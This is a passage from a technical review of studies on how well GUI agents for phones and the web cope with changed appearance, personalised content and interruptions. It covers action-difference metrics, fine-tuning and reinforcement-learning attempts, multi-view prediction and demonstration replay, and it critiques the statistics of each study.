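### Different steps to the same result

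An agent can complete a task in both conditions but take a different route. To measure this, Wu and colleagues compare the steps of a disturbed run with those of a clean one. They describe each step by the relevant state of the screen before it, the action, and the state afterwards. They then find the smallest number of edits that turns one sequence into the other, where an edit substitutes, deletes or inserts a step. With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N steps in the clean run,

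action difference rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose an agent needs four steps on a clean shop page to find a white dress and report its name. On the disturbed page, it first closes a banner and then takes the same four steps, so the rate is 1/4, or 0.25. If it also opens the wrong dress and goes back, those two extra steps raise the rate to 3/4, or 0.75.

When both runs succeeded, the average rate was 0.81. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that disturbances substantially change how agents work even when the outcome stays the same. However, they do not report a comparison between clean runs, which would show how much an agent's route varies without disturbances. They could calculate this baseline from the three clean runs they already have of each task.

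The text-shadow result gives a rough idea of the ordinary variation between runs. Among pairs of successful runs, the rate under this purely visual change was 0.24, and two clean runs of those tasks would probably differ by about that much or less. A pop-up with a tiny close button had a rate of 1.60, which is too far above 0.24 to dismiss as ordinary variation, though closing the pop-up takes at least one extra step. Subtracting 0.24 from 0.81 would not isolate the effect of the disturbances, because the tasks differ from one disturbance to another and longer tasks allow more variation.

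A high rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. Under visual disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E had a rate of 1.69 and kept seven of its eight successes, while AppAgent had a rate of 0.70 and kept three. The rate rises when an agent takes many extra steps to try several ways around an obstacle, and giving up early leaves fewer differences to count.

GPT-5.5 judged the success of each run and the match between steps. On a sample, it agreed with human reviewers on success 94.4% of the time and on safety 97.2%, which is consistent with agreement on 34 and 35 of 36 runs. The judge's instructions include the name of the disturbance, which could bias its verdicts. Leaving out the name would remove that risk.

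The reviewers also attempted a sample of the disturbed tasks and completed all of them within ten steps. This shows that the sampled tasks were still possible, although the reviewers were experienced researchers from the team.

### Smaller displays, dark themes and rotated phones

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind WebRRSBench) uses a program instead of a model to check success. It pairs each of AndroidWorld's 116 simulated-phone tasks with one of 24 perturbations. The published percentages imply that 44 tasks had a change to what the agent sees, 28 had a fault in carrying out its actions, such as a dropped tap, and 44 had an interruption, such as a pop-up.

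Most of the changes to what the agent sees are ordinary phone settings, including larger text (1.35 times normal), smaller text (0.82 times), dark mode and landscape orientation. Two others reduce both the display density, which makes everything smaller, and the screen's size in pixels. Liu, Da and colleagues also include a different date format and a partly loaded page, which alter or hide content as well as changing its appearance.

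The tests covered eight open models from the GUI-Owl and UI-TARS families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models were given screenshots and a history of past actions. Overall success rates for the six GUI-Owl models fell by 13 to 25 percentage points. The table shows the success rates (%) of two of them before and after perturbation.

| Model | What the agent sees | Action faults | Interruptions |
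|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 54.6 → 29.6 | 42.9 → 30.4 | 31.8 → 29.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.8 → 43.2 | 50.0 → 30.4 | 61.4 → 35.2 |

Liu, Da and colleagues conclude that changes to what the agent sees caused the largest and most uniform losses. That is true of the 4B model, but these changes caused the smallest of the 8B model's three losses. The 8B model completed 25 of the 44 tasks on the clean phone and 19 on the altered one, with one run per task in each condition. A net loss of six tasks is statistically significant only if the model completed no task on the altered phone that it had failed on the clean one.

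The figures for UI-TARS are weaker evidence. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's reported loss on this group of tasks is 34.7 points, from 64.2% to 29.6%. But the clean score is a published result for the whole benchmark, which the researchers reuse for all three groups. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation, because the two scores come from different sets of tasks and possibly different test conditions.

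#### The compact display

The compact display setting, which scales density to 0.85 and screen size to 0.94 of their normal values, stands out because it lowered the success rate of all six GUI-Owl models, on average from 59.4% to 12.5%. Judging by the percentages, there were only about eight tasks, the same ones for every model, but the drop is too large and consistent to attribute to chance.

The cause is less clear. According to Liu, Da and colleagues, the models had learned where controls usually are and kept tapping the old positions, in extreme cases dozens of times. Mismatched coordinates, which may have been a problem in Sun and colleagues' test with shrunken screenshots, could produce similar behavior. If a screen 2,400 pixels tall shrank to 2,256 and the software still used the old height, a tap meant for height 2,000 would land at 2,128, far enough away to miss an ordinary button.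 Changing the density but not the screen size would separate the two explanations.

Liu, Da and colleagues don't list the more extreme version, which scales density to 0.76 and size to 0.88, among the three most damaging perturbations. If small controls were the whole problem, this version should have done at least as much harm as the milder one, but the two were paired with different tasks, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of size.

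Dark mode was one of the most harmful changes for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, but the 8B model did better with it than without it. Dark mode normally leaves every control in place, so the 32B model's losses are hard to explain by reliance on remembered positions. Each result comes from one run on a handful of tasks, so either could be due to chance. Landscape orientation harmed both models, which is easier to explain because it rearranges the whole screen.

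Models can also get stuck on unaltered screens. Liu, Da and colleagues added a routine that checks whether GUI-Owl-7B is repeating itself or has lost track of its task. Failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 on the altered phones and from 44 to 35 on the clean ones. Some failures that seem to be caused by the new layout may therefore come from a general weakness that the layout exposes.

### The same request on ten users' phones

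Two people can have the same phone, app and theme but see different screens because their messages, playlists and recommendations differ. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, simulated this for ten users. For each user, they filled the lists in ten imitation apps with items that matched a description of the user's interests. Most lists had 20 items. The menus, buttons and underlying software stayed the same for everyone.

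Each user had 120 tasks. Half had a common target that appeared on all ten phones, with the same instruction for every user. The other half had a personal target from the user's own content. Half of the instructions named the target, and the rest described it, for example as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas".

Six open models completed 50.0% of the tasks on average. They completed 53.5% of tasks with common targets and 46.6% of tasks with personal ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). The difference was much clearer between tasks that named the target (59.3%) and tasks that described it (40.7%).

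Success rates ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users. On common targets alone, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was 6.9 points, and chance could account for much of it. Each user had 360 runs of that kind, 60 tasks with six models. If every run were a coin toss, the gap among ten identical users would average about 8 points. Chance would produce a smaller gap in real runs, which are more predictable because some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible. The 13.6-point gap on personal targets is harder to attribute to chance, but those tasks differed between users.

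Park and colleagues also counted how many requests a model completed for all ten users. MAI-UI-8B did best on this measure, completing 25.8% of requests for all ten, though it completed 53.4% of tasks overall. The measure is very strict. Even if all ten screens were identical, a model with a 90% chance of success on every run would complete a request all ten times only 35% of the time. Running each request ten times on one user's phone would show how much of the inconsistency comes from differences between the users' screens.

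#### Arrangement or content?

A longer list of messages, a different order or a similar title nearby could each lead an agent to the wrong item. The main results don't separate failures caused by arrangement from those caused by content. Separating them is difficult because Park and colleagues both shuffled the lists and filled them with different items, so a target shared across phones had a different position and different neighbours on each one.

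In a comparison of the smaller goals that make up each task, all six models did worse on screens that vary between users than on screens that are the same for everyone, by 7.0 to 15.4 points. But the goals on varying screens are usually harder. Picking one post out of 20 is more difficult than pressing a tab at the bottom of the app, no matter whose phone it is.

Training the models on the apps helped mainly on the shared screens. After Qwen3-VL-8B learned from demonstrations on other users' phones, its success rate at these smaller goals rose from 74.6% to 92.3% there, but only from 67.6% to 71.9% on the varying screens. Knowing the fixed parts of an app evidently isn't enough to find the right item in a changing list.

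Models often chose the wrong item before the target had appeared on the screen, for example by opening a post with a similar title instead of scrolling on. This error depends partly on how the items are arranged, because a target at the top would be visible from the start. In other cases the target was already visible and the model chose another video from the same list, which points more to confusion over content or position on the screen.

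Two further sets of phones could separate the effect of arrangement from that of content. In the first set, every phone would have the same items in a different order. In the second, the target would stay in the same place while the items around it changed. The experimenter would also need to repeat some runs on an unchanged phone.

### Real screens and mixed causes

Realistic tests reveal failures that tests on an undisturbed app would miss. AppAgent, for example, could not complete any task after a call, notification or keyboard disturbance. Realistic tests also show how a setting affects the whole task, including the agent's attempts to recover from a mistake, but they make it harder to trace a failure to one cause. Turning a phone to landscape, for instance, changes the shape of the screenshot, moves the controls and pushes some of them out of view.

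The most realistic data in these studies come from FingerTip 20K, which contains recordings from 83 people's phones. Park and colleagues tested six models on 103,199 recorded steps from 102 apps. They grouped consecutive steps on the same screen and counted a group as successful only if the model chose the correct action at every step. The models' success rate was 4.9 percentage points lower on screens with text that appeared for only one user.

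Those are real screens with real content, but the comparison can't establish that the personal text caused the failures. The screens also differed in task, app, and number of steps, and a model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer group. Because 86% of the groups contained personal text, the remaining 14% may be unusual in other ways, such as coming from simple settings menus.

A saved copy of a real website doesn't behave entirely like the live site. On the copies that Wu and colleagues used, pressing "Add to Cart" often produces an error because the page isn't connected to a working shop. They therefore told the judge to count the right click as a success whatever happened next. This is a sensible way to score the task, but an agent that sees an unexpected error may then take actions it wouldn't take on the live site.

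None of the three studies compares a website before and after its owner redesigns it, which is the change that someone who runs an agent every day is most likely to face. An experimenter could save both versions and keep only the tasks that people can complete on each, then apply the new colours, order and wording to the old page separately. Tests on the full redesign would show how many tasks fail in practice, and tests on the partial versions would help explain why.

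## Attempts to make models less sensitive to appearance

Developers can try to prepare a model for changes in colour or zoom by training it on many versions of the same screen. Roboticists call this technique domain randomisation. The hope is that if the simulated scenes vary enough, the real world will look like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. It then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

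*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a short formal account of why this can work. Let x stand for everything in a scene that matters for the answer, e for everything that doesn't, and o(x, e) for the resulting picture. Training then minimises

average error = mean of loss(o(x, e), y) over many combinations of x and e,

where y is the right answer. If y doesn't depend on e, a model that uses e as a cue will often go wrong, so training pushes it to ignore e.

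On a web page, x could be the controls and their labels, e the colour theme, and y the point to click. Changing the theme leaves y unchanged, so the argument applies. But if e is the zoom level or the order of the page, changing it moves the control, so y changes too. A model that ignored the zoom level would click the old position. Models instead have to learn to find the same control at new coordinates, which is probably harder than learning to ignore a colour.

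### Two fine-tuning experiments

Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. They used a cheap form called LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Apart from a scaling constant, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The narrow dimension they share is the rank. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, but a rank-8 correction to it has only 64,000.

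| | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
| LoRA rank | 16 | 8 |
| Task | Name the most important button | Click a given control |
| Right answer | Most common choice of 12 models | Control's position on the page |
| Training data | At most about 580 pages | 6,500 or about 25,000 examples |
| Test data | At most 73 pages | 390 items in each version |
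| Result | Colour score rose from 73.1% to 80.1% | Drop from zooming stayed between 5.4 and 5.9 points |

#### A higher colour score

The 7-point gain doesn't show that the model became less sensitive to colour, because Liu and colleagues don't give separate scores for original and recoloured pages after training. Suppose accuracy rose from 75% to 82% on the originals and from 71% to 78% on the recoloured copies. The average would rise by 7 points, but the model would still score 4 points lower on the recoloured copies.

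The gain may come from the labels, because training on the most common choice of 12 models teaches Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict that choice, whether or not it learns to ignore colour. In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained the same model to assign elements of unaltered pages to regions such as the top bar or a sidebar, and its accuracy rose from 67.6% to 96.9%. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model how a benchmark labels elements even when the appearance of the pages is not changed.

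The starting score of 73.1% is also puzzling, because in the main results the same model scored 63.9% on the original pages and 59.3% on the recoloured ones. Liu and colleagues describe the 73.1% as an average over easy, medium and hard settings, but they say elsewhere that the colour task has no difficulty levels. The fine-tuning test may have used different pages or stronger recolouring.

The test set was also small. They kept a tenth of the data for testing, which is at most 73 of the 729 pages, so a difference of 7 points is about five pages. At a flip rate of 15%, a paired test of that size could reliably detect only changes of about 13 points or more. They also don't state whether they always kept both copies of a page together in either the training or the test data. If the original was in the training data and the recoloured copy was in the test data, the model had already been trained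 on the answer.

#### An unchanged drop from zooming

Wang and colleagues measured the drop directly. They altered pages from Mind2Web's training set with the same program that made their test pages, and used a larger grounding model to filter out bad examples. Of three sets of 6,500 examples, one contained restyled pages, one contained zoomed and small-text pages, and one contained all three kinds. A larger set had eight variants, five of them restyled. As a control, they also trained on 25,000 examples from ordinary grounding datasets.

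The table averages results across direct and relational instructions, with and without written reasoning. The drops, in percentage points, come from the published counts of answers that got worse and answers that got better.

| Training data | Accuracy on normal pages | Drop from zooming | Drop from restyling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 6,500 restyled | 63.1% | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 6,500 zoomed or small text | 63.1% | 5.9 | 2.2 |
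| 6,500 of all three kinds | 63.1% | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 25,000 altered, one pass | 62.9% | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 25,000 altered, three passes | 61.4% | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 25,000 ordinary | 62.9% | 5.6 | 1.9 |

No version was better on average, but most were only slightly worse. The difference between 63.3% and 63.1% is about three answers out of 1,560. The clearest drop came after three training passes over the larger set, which also lowered accuracy on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-V2 by about 6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data made the drop larger. But one pass over a set of the same size lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the repeated passes may have mattered more than the amount of data.

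They also suggest that the model overfitted to quirks of the altered pages, because its performance fell more on the kinds of change it had trained on. The averages in the table don't support this, since training on altered examples and training on ordinary ones led to almost the same drops. With direct instructions, the flip rate under restyling rose from 11.2% to about 14% or more in every trained version, including the one trained only on ordinary examples, so the restyled pages can't be the only cause.

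#### Why the results need not conflict

Choosing the most important button is partly a matter of convention, which a few hundred labelled pages may be enough to teach. UI-TARS had already learned to locate controls from about 50 billion tokens of interface data, so a small correction could teach it less. The two teams also measured different things. A model's overall score can rise while the drop caused by a change in appearance stays the same, so neither model may have become more robust.

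Wang and colleagues conclude only that their training recipe failed, leaving open whether another could work. They tried a single rank, 8, which trains 0.042% of the model's weights. All their zoomed training pages were at 70%, although domain randomisation depends on variety. But the test also used 70%, so the model failed to improve even at the zoom level it was trained on.

### Restyling pictures of screens

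Restyling a web page is easy because its CSS is available, but many training sets of phone interfaces contain only screenshots. In *Imagine to Act*, Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained an image-editing model to produce new phone screens. Among other uses, they had it recolour or retheme screenshots, prompting it to keep the layout and text.

Qwen3-VL-4B completed 42.67% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks after training on real recordings, and 47.41% when the training data also included restyled screenshots, a gain of five or six tasks. Ning and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to greater robustness to surface changes, but they tested the model only on standard benchmarks. The gain could have come from having more training examples, so it isn't evidence of robustness until someone repeats the test with changed themes.

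An image editor can also make the labels wrong. A browser reports exactly where a button is after a CSS edit, but an image editor only roughly preserves the layout, so the button may move while its recorded position stays the same. When Ning and colleagues trained the 4B model only on generated screens, its accuracy at locating targets in the harder of two test sets fell from 77.0% to 64.7%, with the largest drop on small targets. The training data also included whole invented tasks, so the restyled screenshots may not have caused the decline.

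### Rewarding correct clicks

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a recorded answer. In reinforcement learning, the model tries an item itself and receives a reward if its click lands inside the target. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same item several times and compares the rewards:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

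If two of eight clicks hit, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of 1.7 and each miss has an advantage of −0.6. Training then makes answers like the hits more likely and answers like the misses less likely. If all eight clicks hit or all miss, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the item.

GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 after further training with click rewards, and it is more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5 at either zoom level. But both models lost 5.8 points of accuracy when the page was zoomed out, averaged over both kinds of instruction, so click rewards alone didn't reduce this loss.

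The rewards might help more if the screen varied during training. *VISTA* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the eight attempts at one screenshot with one attempt at each of eight random crops. Each crop keeps 90% of the screenshot's width and height and contains the whole target, and the software recalculates the target's position. The share of groups of eight attempts with both hits and misses rose from under 5% to around 20%. *VISTA* also added the correct answer as a training example, but only when at least one of the model's attempts had hit the target.

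A stability test compared the original views of 250 examples with eight crops of each. The flip rate was 17.3% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B, 8.3% after standard GRPO and 5.8% after training with varied crops.

These figures come from examples in the training set and from the same kind of crop that the model was trained on, so they probably overstate the benefit on new screens. A more accurate model also has fewer wrong answers that can flip. Compared with standard GRPO, training on varied crops reduced misses on the original views by about a quarter and flips by 30%, so much of the extra stability may reflect higher accuracy. The experiment suggests that training can help with small changes of position. It doesn't test zooming out or a new theme, because the crops move controls and enlarge them by about 11% but never shrink or recolour them.

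### Using the same model differently

Some methods don't change the model's weights. *MVP* (2025) builds on the finding that a single prediction is unreliable. Adding a 28-pixel border to ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots moved GTA1's predicted click by 193 pixels on average. A single prediction was correct 49.8% of the time, but at least one of the two predictions (with and without the border) was correct 57.5% of the time.

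If both predictions were equally accurate, the flip rate was 2 × (57.5 − 49.8), or 15.4%. GTA1's average flip rate in Wang and colleagues' restyling test was 15.6%. The screens and instructions differ, so the close match may be chance, but a plain border can clearly cause many flips. Many of the flips under restyling may therefore be a reaction to any change, rather than to the new theme or order.

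*MVP* runs the model on several views of the screen and combines its predictions. Qiu and colleagues added this to their trained 8B model, and its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 65.8% to 72.0%. The screenshots were ordinary ones, so the gain doesn't measure robustness to a redesign. Combining views should help when the model's errors vary from one view to the next, but it can't help much when a label is too small to read in any of them.

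The gains that *GUI-Lens* and *MEGA-GUI* report from zooming in before clicking were also measured on ordinary screenshots. The method could be tested on the pages rendered at 70% zoom, but enlarging a screenshot doesn't restore detail that the browser never drew. An agent that controls the browser could more simply reset the zoom to 100% before taking the screenshot.

There is more direct evidence for giving the agent a text description of the page. In *Affora*, new themes did not affect the agents that read the page structure. A text description offers less protection when the site's code also changes.

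### Replaying a demonstration in dark mode

*AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids models' sensitivity to appearance by not using a model while a task runs. A user demonstrates the task once, and the software saves the actions along with pictures of what the user clicked. After someone reviews the recording, an agent can command the software to repeat the steps.

To find each target again, the software tries up to three layers:

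1. It looks for a saved picture of the target, 96 by 96 pixels, near the place where the user clicked.
2. If nothing matches closely enough, it searches the whole monitor for a larger picture, 240 by 160 pixels, that includes the target's surroundings.
3. If that also fails, it clicks the same relative position on the monitor as before. A target halfway across and a third of the way down stays there even if the monitor's resolution changes.

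Song and colleagues replayed three tasks, in a notes app, a music player and a messenger, three times each in normal and dark mode. The table shows how many of the 39 targets each layer found.

| Layer | Normal | Dark mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small picture | 29 (74.4%) | 0 (0%) |
| 2. Larger picture | 5 (12.8%) | 2 (5.1%) |
| 3. Recorded position | 5 (12.8%) | 37 (94.9%) |

All nine dark-mode runs succeeded even though the first layer found nothing. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 70% to 100%, which is optimistic because the runs repeated the same 13 clicks three times.

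The software can confirm that a click worked by looking for the saved picture of the next target. In dark mode those pictures no longer matched, so the checks should have failed or at least slowed the runs down. Yet Song and colleagues report no errors, and the average run took 22.3 seconds in both modes. Some steps may have run without this check, in which case a completed run doesn't prove that the task ended as intended. A person could settle this by inspecting the final screens.

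Replaying recorded positions worked because dark mode does not move controls. The runs also took place on the same Mac as the recordings, and the software tries to restore each window's original size and position. If a redesign moved the buttons, the third layer would click whatever had taken their place. The script that D'Oro and colleagues used to repeat an agent's clicks had this problem and rarely succeeded once the screens varied.

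Song and colleagues also tested zoom within the apps, and again all nine runs succeeded. The first layer found 76.9% of the targets, slightly more than in normal mode. A fixed-size picture shouldn't match a button that has become much larger or smaller, so the zoom probably left most of the targets almost unchanged. Song and colleagues don't claim that the method would work after a redesign, and a user would probably have to record the task again.
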